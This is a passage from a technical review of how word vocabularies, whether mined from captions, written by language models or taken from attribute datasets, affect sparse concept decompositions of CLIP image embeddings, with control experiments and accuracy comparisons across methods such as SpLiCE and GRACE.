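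"A Mohs hardness of 10" passed the text filters because it has 21 characters, is not a synonym for any species and does not duplicate another feature. The presence and learnability filters use images, but both rely on CLIP's similarity scores, which can be high for reasons other than visibility. If CLIP's training data included many captions about noisy crows, the text vector of "a loud caw" may lie close to photographs of crows. A decomposition could then give the phrase a positive weight. This might reflect a real association in CLIP, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that CLIP detected a caw in the picture.

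Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes than the 2022 version of GPT-3 that wrote the Label-free CBM and LaBo lists. One of LaBo's top three concepts for the Barberton daisy gives it the dandelion's scientific name, an error that a current model is unlikely to repeat. But "loud, rasping voice" is a correct answer to the question Oikarinen and colleagues asked, because people recognise birds by their calls and the prompt did not require the features to be visible. Using a better model will not remove such entries unless the prompt or a filter restricts the list to visible features.

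Ambiguous class names can also lead a language model to describe the wrong thing. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about "bishop of llandaff", which is a dahlia, it described a clergyman. They added the word "flower" to every class name in the flower dataset, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Crowd workers judged the concepts with the largest weights in LaBo's classifier, up to 100 for each of 11 datasets. On average, they marked 4.8% as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know. The rates for the whole lists could be different, since the workers saw only the highest-weighted concepts.

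A sensible phrase can still be a poor concept if CLIP matches it to the wrong images. Yang and colleagues therefore showed the workers the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept and asked which images the concept described. The workers accepted 14.1% of the images for concepts that LaBo had selected, and 22.5% for concepts picked at random from the same candidates. Yang and colleagues suggest that selection favours more specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. Selection improved the match only on ImageNet. The low resolution of the CIFAR photographs also lowered the averages. Even so, anyone who reuses such a list for a decomposition should expect many of its phrases to have text vectors that do not match their plain meaning.

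### The same prompts give different lists

A language model samples its answers, so its list can change from run to run, unlike one made by counting words. To test how much this matters, Shi and colleagues ran their whole pipeline five times on CIFAR-100. GPT-3.5 produced an average of 26.42 distinct concepts per class, of which 17.49 passed the filters. To compare two lists, they matched each concept in one with at most one concept in the other, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.75 from a sentence encoder. They divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined, counting each matched pair as one concept. This ratio, called the semantic Jaccard similarity, averaged 0.48 over the ten pairs of lists.

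For two lists of equal size, a ratio of 0.48 means that about 65% of the entries in each have a counterpart in the other. The test is also lenient. It accepts a match at a similarity of 0.75, while the filters treat two concepts as duplicates only above 0.9, so two phrases that the pipeline would keep as separate concepts within one list can count as a match between lists. Shi and colleagues report that both the wording and the level of detail varied. They had not recorded a random seed for their original lists, so nobody can regenerate them exactly.

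Classification accuracy can stay almost the same even when regenerating a concept list changes the explanations. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet list a second time and got 4,380 concepts, compared with 4,523 in the original. Accuracy was 71.89% with the new list and 71.95% with the old one, but the explanations of individual images could look quite different. Some concepts, such as "wipes" and "toiletries", appeared in both explanations of a picture but contributed different amounts.

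Changing the language model also changes the list. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) reran the Label-free CBM prompts with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. For a picture of a campus, the old list included "a central quad or lawn", "students" and "institution", while DeepSeek's included "a quad/lawn", "Students" and "educational institution". The capital letter makes no difference because OpenAI's CLIP converts its input to lower case, but the other two changes produce different text vectors. The classifier also spread its weight over more concepts with the new list. Du and colleagues advise caution when using lists written by language models for fine-grained or highly specialised classes.

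The same variation can affect a decomposition, and SpLiCE's centring moves all the atoms whenever the list changes. Making an explanation reproducible therefore requires publishing the list as well as the prompts.

### Terms that people chose for labelling

Attribute lists avoid some of these problems because they are fixed and people have already applied them to images. The best known comes from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs built at Caltech and UC San Diego to study how computers distinguish similar species. Its 312 attributes, such as a blue wing or a spotted head, come from an online tool for identifying birds, and crowd workers marked which ones applied to each photograph. Koh and colleagues later reduced the list to 112. They gave all photographs of a species the attributes marked in most of them, then dropped any attribute that applied to fewer than ten species.

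These labels allow a direct check on the explanation. If a decomposition gives weight to "yellow belly", one can look up whether the annotators saw a yellow belly. Yamaguchi and colleagues checked their zero-shot concept bottleneck model this way. The model picks concepts by regression on CLIP vectors, as SpLiCE does. Its concept accuracy on CUB's attributes was 60.49%, compared with 71.61% for a model trained on the labels. Doing without the labels therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 points, though the attributes seem hard to predict even with them.

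Expert terms also let researchers separate the faults of a list from those of the model that uses it. Debole and colleagues gave several models the original attribute names from three datasets and compared their annotations with the correct labels. To get yes-or-no labels from CLIP, they trained a simple classifier on its embeddings for each attribute. On CUB's 112 attributes, CLIP reached an average precision of 53% (the share of its positive labels that were right) and a recall of 58% (the share of true attributes that it found). On Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn objects with labels such as "red wall" and "cube shaped object", both figures were at or just above 30%. Those terms are specific and visual, so the errors must come from the model. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings are too unlike CLIP's training images.

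Other models did far better on CUB. Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a text description, had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, and LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, had 92% and 66%. However, LLaVA's prompt named the species in the picture. If the labels were the species-level ones that Koh and colleagues prepared, as the number 112 suggests, LLaVA could have answered from general knowledge about the bird without using the image. Species-level labels are also a flawed standard for decomposing a single photograph, because they include a swimming duck's usual belly colour even if the belly is under water.

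The wording of dataset attributes can be unsuitable for CLIP. CUB's makers wrote its attributes as options on a form, where "solid" under "breast pattern" clearly means a single colour. In the list that Debole and colleagues used, this became "solid breast", alongside "all-purpose beak", "perching-like" and "buff wing". Few captions contain such phrases, so there is little reason to expect their text vectors to capture the intended meaning. Rewriting them as ordinary descriptions would probably help, and the dataset's labels would remain valid.

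The larger drawback of lists taken from attribute datasets is their narrow coverage. CUB's list has no entry for water, branches, sky or any animal other than birds. The attributes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, cover hair, make-up and accessories but hardly anything beyond the person. They also include "attractive" and "big nose", whose labels reflect the annotators' opinions.

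MIT-States has a wider range of subjects. Researchers at MIT built it to study how objects change, and labelled each photograph with a noun and an adjective for the object's state, such as "ripe" or "broken". Its adjectives could supplement a mined list dominated by nouns, but a list of only these adjectives would have no word for the object itself, such as "tomato". When used to check a decomposition, the labels can leave out correct adjectives because each photograph has only one. "Fresh" would count as wrong for a tomato labelled "ripe", even if the word fits.

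### ConceptNet

ConceptNet is a general knowledge graph, a network of words and phrases joined by relations such as "is a part of". Volunteers and existing dictionaries supplied most of its content, and none of it was written to label images. There are two ways to use it, and they give very different results.

One way to build the list is to look up each class name in ConceptNet, a knowledge graph, and collect the terms linked to it, as an earlier kind of concept bottleneck model did in 2022. Oikarinen and colleagues compared this with GPT-3 and found that it worked nearly as well on everyday classes. ConceptNet handles common single words best, so they had to split names like "great white shark" and look up "great", "white" and "shark". On CUB, which has 200 bird species, accuracy was 2.19% with the ConceptNet list, compared with 74.31% with the GPT-3 list and 0.5% for random guessing, because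 ConceptNet had no useful terms for names such as "Groove billed Ani".

The second way is to use all the graph's terms as one large vocabulary, without reference to any classes. *From Weights to Concepts* does this with ConceptNet 5.5 to describe directions in the weights of CLIP's image encoder. It describes one direction as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another as "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which together suggest a pair. After CLIP was fine-tuned on CUB, the terms for the changed directions included "black catbird", "chiffchaff" and "red legged tinamous", so the graph evidently contains the names of uncommon birds. The method that failed on CUB looked up the exact class names and relied on the terms linked to them, a step that a decomposition over the whole graph does not need.

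## What accuracy and reconstruction scores can show about a vocabulary

One way to choose a word list is to decompose the same images with each candidate and keep the list that scores best. Researchers mostly report two scores, the reconstruction cosine and the zero-shot accuracy of the rebuilt vectors. Both depend only on vectors, so swapping the labels "dog" and "piano" after the solver had finished would change neither score, even though every explanation containing either word would then be wrong. The scores can therefore show whether a list supplies useful directions, but the link between a direction and its word depends on CLIP's text encoder.

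### Enough words can rebuild any vector

A list of irrelevant words can give a perfect reconstruction if the solver may use enough of them. This follows from the way SpLiCE centres its atoms. Let a_j be the atom of entry j, and let r_j be the distance between that entry's text vector and the mean of the list, so that r_j × a_j = c_j − μ. Adding this up over all M entries gives

r_1 a_1 + r_2 a_2 + … + r_M a_M = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_M) − Mμ = 0

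The distances are all positive, so this is a sum of atoms with positive weights that equals zero. Adding a positive multiple of it to a decomposition raises every weight without changing the rebuilt vector, and a large enough multiple removes all negative weights. Non-negative weights can therefore produce every vector that unrestricted weights can.

Suppose three atoms lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: "dog" at (0, 1), "car" at (0.87, −0.5) and "piano" at (−0.87, −0.5). The vector (0, −1) points directly away from "dog", so it is "dog" with a weight of −1. Because the three atoms add up to zero, adding 1 to every weight leaves the vector unchanged. The new weights, 0 for "dog" and 1 each for "car" and "piano", therefore reconstruct it exactly. A reader would conclude that the image contains a car and a piano, although the vector encodes only the opposite of "dog".

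Because of the relation above, M centred entries span at most M − 1 dimensions. In CLIP's 512-dimensional space, 513 entries are enough to span the space unless their vectors satisfy a further linear relation. No decomposition needs more than 512 entries. If it uses more, their vectors are linearly dependent, so we can adjust the weights without changing the sum until one weight reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most 512 entries.

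A caption-mined list of 15,000 entries is far above this threshold, and so is a list of 15,000 tax-law terms. For either list, the cone that Rocchi and colleagues describe is the whole space, so it contains every image vector. CUB's shorter list of 312 attributes spans at most 311 dimensions, so some image vectors can't be reconstructed exactly, however many attributes the solver uses.

Bhalla and colleagues report that SpLiCE completely recovers CLIP's zero-shot accuracy when it uses 512 words per image. Its accuracy on CIFAR100 was 0.768, compared with 0.750 for the original CLIP vectors. The figures were 0.474 and 0.469 on MIT-States, and 0.552 for both on ImageNet. But almost any long list could match CLIP with that many words, so the result is not evidence for LAION's words in particular.

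A perfect reconstruction would score 0.750 on CIFAR100, so the gain there can't come from better reconstruction. It may come from a detail of the rescaling that Kamiya and colleagues point out in their work on prompts. SpLiCE scales all centred vectors to length one and doesn't restore their original lengths when it adds the mean back. Centred image vectors are usually shorter than one, so the rebuilt vector contains slightly too little of the mean. The mean favours the same classes for every image, so weakening it could raise accuracy a little.

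Kamiya and colleagues also show that a good reconstruction can use words that seem unrelated to the subject. They decomposed prompts before and after training them to classify images better. For satellite pictures of annual crop land, "farmland" and "crops" had high weights before training, while "defend" and "baseman" ranked highly afterwards. Yet the reconstructions, which used about 450 words each, were nearly perfect. Kamiya and colleagues caution that similar words can replace one another in the solution, so some of the change may come from the solver rather than the prompts.

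Comparing two lists therefore requires the same CLIP model and the same small number of words per image for both. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which tests another decomposition method on ImageNet, reports that reconstruction cosine rises with the number of concepts. With the same number of concepts, the cosine was lower for a CLIP model with 768 dimensions than for one with 512.

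### Real words against random directions

Even at a fixed number of words, a vocabulary's score means little unless researchers compare it with the score of a control vocabulary, a deliberately meaningless or irrelevant list put through the same procedure.

In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues compared their 15,000 LAION entries with 15,000 random vectors, drawn from a 512-dimensional normal distribution and scaled to length one. They also learned two dictionaries of the same size, one to reconstruct MSCOCO's image embeddings from few entries and the other to do the same for its caption embeddings. The LAION entries gave far higher zero-shot accuracy than the random and learned dictionaries, but their reconstruction cosine was often no better than that of the random vectors. In a test that matched images with captions, the LAION entries did best when decompositions were short. Above 30 words, the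 dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding the image for a caption.

A rough calculation shows why random vectors can reach such high cosine scores. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The best match among 15,000 random vectors will have a cosine of roughly 0.175, about four standard deviations above zero, and will account for 3% of the fixed vector's squared length. A greedy solver that keeps picking the best match for what remains would reach a cosine of about 0.52 after ten picks and 0.68 after twenty.

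Adding the image mean back raises the score further, because all photographs share it. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine of around 0.3 between embeddings of the same kind. If that figure holds for images, a cosine of 0.52 between the centred vectors becomes a reconstruction cosine of about 0.64. Even a decomposition at right angles to the centred image would score about 0.26, so a respectable-looking score may be close to what meaningless directions achieve.

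Zero-shot accuracy is harder to obtain by chance because it depends on particular directions. Suppose an image's centred vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the class depends only on the first coordinate: positive means "dog" and negative means "cat". The vectors (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) both have a cosine of 0.6 with the image, but the first gives "dog" and the second gives "cat". LAION's words evidently preserve the directions that separate classes much better than random vectors do. Accuracy doesn't show whether their low cosine reflects noise in the embedding or words missing from the list.

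Accuracy doesn't show that the chosen words describe the picture. A photo of a dog could be classified correctly from "leash" and "kennel" even if it shows neither. Accuracy also rises when the rebuilt vector gives the right label for an image that CLIP misclassified, so some researchers report faithfulness, the share of images for which the rebuilt and original vectors lead to the same prediction.

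Accuracy and faithfulness (how often a method agrees with CLIP) can rank methods differently. Peirone and colleagues measured both on ImageNet in 2026, using a CLIP model with 61.92% accuracy. SpLiCE with a LAION list scored 42.91% on accuracy and 51.33% on faithfulness. EXPLAIN-R, with a list mined from ImageNet captions, scored much higher on accuracy (50.77%) but slightly lower on faithfulness (50.19%). Since EXPLAIN-R was right more often than it agreed with CLIP, it must have correctly classified some images that CLIP got wrong. The methods differed as well as the lists, so these results can't show which vocabulary is better.

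Research on language models offers a more direct test of whether a good reconstruction uses the right directions. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rewrite a model's internal vectors as short sums of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. This gave them 32 directions per dimension, close to the 29 in SpLiCE's list. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

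On real activations from a language model, dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting values explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. The recovery rates don't apply to SpLiCE, which takes its atoms from a fixed list instead of learning them. But its reconstructions call for the same caution, because a short sum of atoms can come close to a vector without containing the directions that produced it.

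The random vectors that Bhalla and colleagues used as a control never passed through a text encoder. Any list of text might have an advantage over them in zero-shot classification, which compares the rebuilt vector with the text vectors of class names. Ruling this out requires a control made of irrelevant text, which researchers have tried mainly on trained classifiers.

### Classifiers that work with any words

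In a concept bottleneck model, a concept's score can carry information unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. One test for leakage keeps only the concepts known to be irrelevant and measures how much accuracy remains.

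In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole vocabulary with control lists. One had 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "gsankm", and another had words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "delegation". With either list, a linear bottleneck model still exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

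A linear concept model can classify images accurately even if its words have nothing to do with the classes. Let x be the image embedding. A matrix W_c turns x into concept scores, W_c x, and a matrix W_f turns those into class scores, W_f W_c x. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. Suppose x has two coordinates, and the scores for "magistrate" and "delegation" are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If x₁ distinguishes cats from dogs, training can recover it as half the sum of the two scores, whatever the words mean. Label-free CBM has this linear structure, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the words GPT-3 wrote are suitable.

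A linear model can classify images accurately with fewer phrases than the embedding has dimensions. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) drew random phrases from a dictionary and scored images on them with a 512-dimensional CLIP model. On CIFAR-10, 64 phrases were enough for about 90% accuracy, compared with 94.59% for a classifier trained directly on the embeddings.

Wang and Paschke propose reporting a vocabulary's accuracy as a percentage gain over the accuracy of the same number of random phrases. For concepts chosen by LaBo's method, the gain was only 1.9% on CIFAR-10 (90.93% accuracy, compared with 89.20% for random phrases) but 24.7% on CUB (65.13% compared with 52.23%). Relevant words made far more difference for CUB's bird species than for CIFAR-10's ten classes of everyday objects, so benchmarks like CIFAR-10 are poorly suited to comparing vocabularies.

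To make accuracy depend on the words, Tapli and colleagues inserted a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two layers of the network that predicts concept scores, so the matrices no longer merge into one. On ImageNet100, accuracy with random strings fell roughly 25 points below accuracy with relevant words. Accuracy with relevant words fell too, from 90.37% to 85.56% in models that also learned from an ordinary classifier's predictions. Random strings still gave about 60% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing.

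The 25-point drop may not measure meaning. The network learns to imitate similarity scores from SAIL, another model that compares images with text, and those scores are linear in SAIL's image embedding. A perfect imitation would bring back the original problem, so part of the drop may occur only because the scores for random strings are harder to imitate.

The algebra does not apply to SpLiCE's zero-shot scores because it needs a classifier trained on labelled images, which can give each concept a positive or negative weight for every class. SpLiCE trains no such weights. Instead, it picks a few words for each image by how well they rebuild its vector. Wang and Paschke's results also suggest that sparsity helps, since penalising the number of concepts in use generally lowered accuracy with random phrases.

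Leakage becomes a concern again when someone trains a classifier on the decompositions. Bhalla and colleagues did this for MIT-States and got an accuracy of 0.883 with 4 or 7 words per image and 0.882 with 27. The original CLIP vectors also scored 0.883. Since accuracy hardly changed between 4 words and 27, it is unlikely to show which of two reasonable word lists is better.

Peirone and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the activity in a video, such as cooking or sport, from decomposition weights alone. SpLiCE's weights gave a mean average precision of 86.1, against 72.5 for weights from their own method. But the classifiers used about 633 concepts with SpLiCE and 28.5 with the other method. SpLiCE also scored lower on disentanglement, which measures how far each concept is tied to a single activity (8.9 against 53.4). Its more accurate predictions therefore relied on concepts that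 overlapped heavily between activities, which makes those concepts less useful as explanations.

### An entropy score that needs no classifier

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a list before training anything, so in principle it could serve decompositions as well. For each image, they compute the similarity to every concept and standardise it using the mean and standard deviation over the training images. They keep the 100 highest values and convert them into probabilities p that add up to one. The score is the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over the images:

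entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over the 100 concepts)

The entropy is zero if one concept has all the probability, and ln 100 = 4.605 if all 100 have equal shares. A low value means a typical image matches a few concepts much better than the others.

| Vocabulary | SAIL, ImageNet100 | CLIP, ImageNet100 | CLIP, CUB | CLIP, Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (written by GPT-3, or CUB's attributes) | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
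| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the relevant list has the same entropy as 39 equally likely concepts, compared with 90 for the Roman law list and 96 for random strings. With CLIP, the relevant and Roman law lists are nearly tied on ImageNet100, and the Roman law list scores better on CUB and Places365. Tapli and colleagues warn that a list must be assessed separately for each model. Their CLIP results suggest that the score can be used to detect random strings but not to distinguish relevant words from irrelevant ones.

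### Random text beside a class name

The best-known control of this kind is WaffleCLIP, from *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It uses neither a trained classifier nor a decomposition. Researchers had already improved CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by adding features written by GPT-3 to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging an image's similarity over all the prompts for a class. WaffleCLIP replaces those features with random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57% with the random text, 58.56% with GPT-3's features and 57.34% with the class name alone.

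Roth and colleagues think most of the gain comes from averaging over many versions of a prompt. When they used only the best-matching feature for each class instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell slightly below that of plain CLIP. The content of the features still had some effect. Giving each class another class's features reduced accuracy on the eight datasets to 55.03%, and GPT-3's features changed more individual predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text scored higher.

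All of these prompts contain the class name, so a prompt that combines "waffle" with "foot loud" still has a vector close to that of "waffle". In a decomposition, "foot loud" would be a separate atom, without a class name to give it a useful direction. WaffleCLIP therefore gives no reason to expect random text to work as well as real words in SpLiCE. It does show that an LLM-written list may raise accuracy for reasons other than its content, so a control list of the same size and form is needed to test whether the content matters.

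For a sparse decomposition, such a control would pass random strings or Roman law terms through the same text encoder, with as many entries as the real list and as many words per image. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Tapli and colleagues ran this test. Centring could distort its result. If the encoder gives random strings nearly identical vectors, subtracting their own mean and rescaling will magnify the small differences until the atoms point in all directions. Centring both lists on one common mean avoids this, because the random strings keep the component they share. Their atoms then point towards one side, and there may be no way to add them with positive weights and get zero. If there isn't, even a very long list of them may be unable to rebuild every image.

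## What changes when one vocabulary replaces another

Several teams have run one method on the same images with two different word lists to measure how a list's source affects the score. But the lists also differ in other ways, each of which can change the score by itself. A list mined from captions is usually longer than one written by a language model, has shorter entries, and often includes the names of the test classes.

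### Swapping the list inside SpLiCE

In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues replaced their LAION vocabulary with an LLM-written one that Label-free CBM and two other methods had used. Zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction cosine on CIFAR100 fell significantly. They show the drop in a chart but don't give the numbers. They conclude that SpLiCE needs a large vocabulary that is not tied to one task.

The difference in list size could explain part of the drop. When Shi and colleagues ran Label-free CBM's prompts for CIFAR-100, about 17 concepts per class, roughly 1,750 in all, passed the filters. If Bhalla and colleagues used a list of about that length, their own list of 15,000 was more than eight times as long.

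Class names probably matter more. CIFAR100 class names such as "camel" and "kangaroo" are among the 10,000 most frequent caption words. The zero-shot test compares the rebuilt vector with the text vector of "A photo of a kangaroo", and SpLiCE can get close to that vector by giving "kangaroo" a large weight. Label-free CBM's filters remove class names, so the solver has to use phrases like "a long tail", which may describe the picture correctly but leave the rebuilt vector closer to another class. A fairer test would remove the class names from both lists or add them to both.

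The number of words per image may also have differed. At the same λ, a list that matches the images poorly tends to produce shorter decompositions, which usually score lower. Bhalla and colleagues do not state whether they adjusted λ to keep the lengths equal.

They also used a third measure, semantic relevance, which compares a decomposition with what people wrote about the picture. They took the human captions of MSCOCO images, removed words such as "the" and "of", and embedded each remaining word with CLIP. If A is the set of caption words and B is the set of words with non-zero weight in the decomposition, the measure is the Hausdorff distance between them:

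distance(A, B) = the larger of
- the greatest distance from any word in A to its nearest word in B
- the greatest distance from any word in B to its nearest word in A

Suppose the caption words are "dog", "running" and "beach", and SpLiCE returns "dog", "sand" and "flickr". "Dog" matches exactly, so its distance is 0. Suppose also that "beach" and "sand" are 0.3 apart, "running" is 0.5 from the nearest word in the decomposition, and "flickr" is 0.8 from the nearest caption word. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, 0.8. Without "flickr", it would be 0.5, the distance for "running".

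The measure thus depends entirely on the worst match, so one stray word can outweigh a dozen good ones. It also puts LLM-written phrases at a disadvantage, because the caption words are single words and a phrase such as "a large, muscular body" will be some distance from all of them even if it fits the animal. In their discussion of the LLM-written list, Bhalla and colleagues mention losses only in accuracy and cosine.

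The comparison of MSCOCO words with LAION words is much better controlled, because the procedure and the vocabulary size were the same. The two lists did almost equally well on CIFAR100 in both accuracy and cosine similarity, but they may not have been very different. The paper does not report how many words they share, though both probably include the common names of animals, vehicles and household objects. If SpLiCE mostly picks those words for CIFAR100, swapping the lists mainly changes words it would not have used anyway.

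### Which explanations people preferred

Bhalla and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations of 20 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs that the models had classified correctly. They compared SpLiCE with Label-free CBM and with IP-OMP, an earlier method that writes a CLIP image vector as a sparse sum of concepts chosen for one classification task. For each photograph, participants saw the six most important concepts from each of two methods and rated them from 1 to 5 on relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction and informativeness. Participants rated SpLiCE significantly higher than both other methods on relevance to the image and on informativeness, at the 0.01 level.

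The vocabulary may have contributed to this preference, but the methods also differed. Label-free CBM ranks concepts by how much they contribute to the predicted class, and IP-OMP allows negative weights. SpLiCE selects words that together reconstruct the image vector, which gives it an advantage when people judge relevance to the image. SpLiCE can also name the object, as in "retriever dog" for a curly-coated retriever. That is more informative than a list of body parts, but Label-free CBM's filters would probably have removed the phrase for being too close to a class name.

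To isolate the effect of the vocabulary, researchers could show people two SpLiCE decompositions of each photograph, made with different lists but the same number of words. Bhalla and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### Common English words against an LLM-written list

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a method whose word list can be changed without further training. It starts with an ordinary image classifier and trains a small network to map the classifier's image features into the space of a sentence encoder, where an image's similarity to the class names reproduces the classifier's original predictions. A concept's score for an image is the similarity between their vectors, and the concept's weight for a class is its similarity to the class name.

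On ImageNet, a general word list gave higher accuracy than an LLM-written one with all four classifiers tested, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. With ViT-B/16, for example, accuracy was 79.30% with the general list and 76.37% with the LLM-written one.

The general list is based on the 20,000 most common English words. The researchers removed class names, their individual words, synonyms, broader categories and related species. For the class "tiger shark", for example, they removed "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal". Class names therefore cannot explain the general list's advantage. The paper does not identify the LLM-written list where it reports these results, but it is probably the one that Oikarinen and colleagues made for ImageNet with GPT-3, which the paper uses for its illustrated examples. That list has about 4,500 entries, less than a quarter of the general list's original length.

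The researchers blame the LLM-written list's lower accuracy on spurious and hallucinated associations, but their own formula suggests another explanation. Let f be the mapped image vector, u the vector of a class name, and C a matrix with one concept vector in each row. The score of the class is

score = f · (CᵀC) · u

The vocabulary affects the score only through CᵀC, a square matrix that describes how strongly the word list covers each direction of the space. If the list covers all directions equally, CᵀC is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the predictions are identical to the original classifier's, whatever the words mean.

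Suppose f is (0.8, 0.6), "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1). With one concept along each axis, say "whiskers" and "leash", the scores are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". Adding "kennel" along the same axis as "leash" doubles the score for "dog" to 1.2. The prediction changes to "dog" because the list now has more words for dogs than for cats, even though none of the words is a hallucination.

A longer list tends to cover the sentence encoder's 384-dimensional space more evenly. If the concept vectors pointed in random directions, the most strongly covered direction would count about 1.7 times as much as the least covered one with 20,000 entries, and about 3.3 times as much with 4,500. A list of real words about ImageNet's classes, over a hundred of which are dog breeds, is probably less even than a random one. Size and evenness could therefore account for a gap of 2 or 3 points even if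 there were no hallucinations. Testing a general list cut down to 4,500 words would show how much of the gap is due to size.

The test also provides little direct evidence about SpLiCE, because it does not use CLIP and every concept on the list contributes to every prediction, whereas SpLiCE chooses a few words per image.

### ImageNet captions against web captions

Peirone and colleagues (2026) compared two large mined lists using GRACE, their method for decomposing CLIP embeddings. GRACE first computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each concept's text vector. A small trained network then multiplies each similarity by an image-dependent factor between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. GRACE rebuilds the image vector by taking the weighted sum of the concept vectors and applying a learned rotation.

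GRACE learns one mapping for all images, whereas SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for each image. GRACE's training keeps each rebuilt vector closer to its own original than to other images' vectors and preserves the similarities between images. Two further loss terms favour short decompositions and similar weights for images of the same class.

Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on ImageNet with each of two vocabularies. One was the 18,490-entry list made for EXPLAIN-R from machine-written captions of ImageNet pictures, and the other was a LAION list of 15,000. They tested the results on ImageNet and, with no further training, on Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower) and Food101 (101 dishes). They then repeated the experiment with an extra training goal, which pushes the rebuilt vectors to have the same similarities to image captions as the original vectors. The table gives accuracy,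 followed by faithfulness, in per cent:

| Vocabulary | Captions in training | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet captions | no | 48.04 / 60.15 | 32.14 / 41.78 | 62.67 / 66.83 |
| LAION | no | 47.36 / 59.87 | 25.11 / 31.92 | 61.60 / 64.84 |
| ImageNet captions | yes | 47.84 / 60.68 | 28.82 / 41.18 | 63.24 / 67.49 |
| LAION | yes | 48.27 / 60.96 | 28.57 / 36.79 | 60.80 / 64.65 |

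Peirone and colleagues conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary, and most of their results support this. On ImageNet, the two lists are less than one point apart. On the everyday photographs of Flickr30K and MSCOCO, they differ by at most 1.2 points in how often the correct caption ranks first when searching with an image, and in how often the correct image ranks first when searching with a caption.

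The flower results do not fit the claim. Without captions in training, the LAION list scores 7 points lower in accuracy than the ImageNet list, a drop of more than a fifth, and almost 10 points lower in faithfulness. Adding captions makes the accuracies nearly equal, but it does so by lowering the ImageNet list's accuracy by 3.3 points as well as raising LAION's by 3.5. The faithfulness gap is still 4.4 points, so the two versions agree with CLIP to different degrees even though they are right about equally often. On Food101, adding captions widens the accuracy gap from 1.1 to 2.4 points.

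The ImageNet list may do better on flowers because it has more words for them. Counting how many of the 102 flower names each list contains would help check this, but Peirone and colleagues do not report that count. The ImageNet list also has 3,490 more entries and comes from captions of the same images that GRACE trained on, so it may suit that training better. Each setting has only one reported result. Repeated training runs would show whether the 3-point changes on Flowers102 are larger than the usual variation between runs.

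In the same experiments, changing the method affected accuracy more than changing the list. With a LAION list and the same CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy was 42.91% for SpLiCE and 47.36% for GRACE, a difference of 4.5 points. Changing GRACE's list made a difference of only 0.7 points. However, GRACE had the advantage of training on ImageNet images and their class labels, which SpLiCE does not use.

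On Flowers102, changing the word list improved faithfulness more than changing the method did. Replacing SpLiCE with GRACE, both using the LAION list, raised faithfulness from 26.12% to 31.92%. Replacing GRACE's LAION list with the ImageNet list raised it further, to 41.78%.

### New lists for a classifier that has already been trained

Du and colleagues (2025) report the largest drops, which occurred when they swapped word lists in a trained concept bottleneck model. Such models normally have a fixed set of weights for each concept, so a new list requires retraining. In their Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model, a second network (a hypernetwork) takes a concept's text vector and outputs the concept's weight for every class, so in principle it can handle phrases that were not in its training data.

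Du and colleagues trained the model with GPT-3's concepts. They then replaced the whole list with concepts that DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o wrote in response to the same kinds of prompt. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with the larger of their two image models and no retraining:

| Dataset | GPT-3 (used in training) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.21 | 94.89 | 94.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.63 | 62.27 | 59.67 |
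| CUB | 80.52 | 23.06 | 28.69 |
| Places365 | 51.39 | 37.24 | 35.70 |
| ImageNet | 80.62 | 51.70 | 50.56 |

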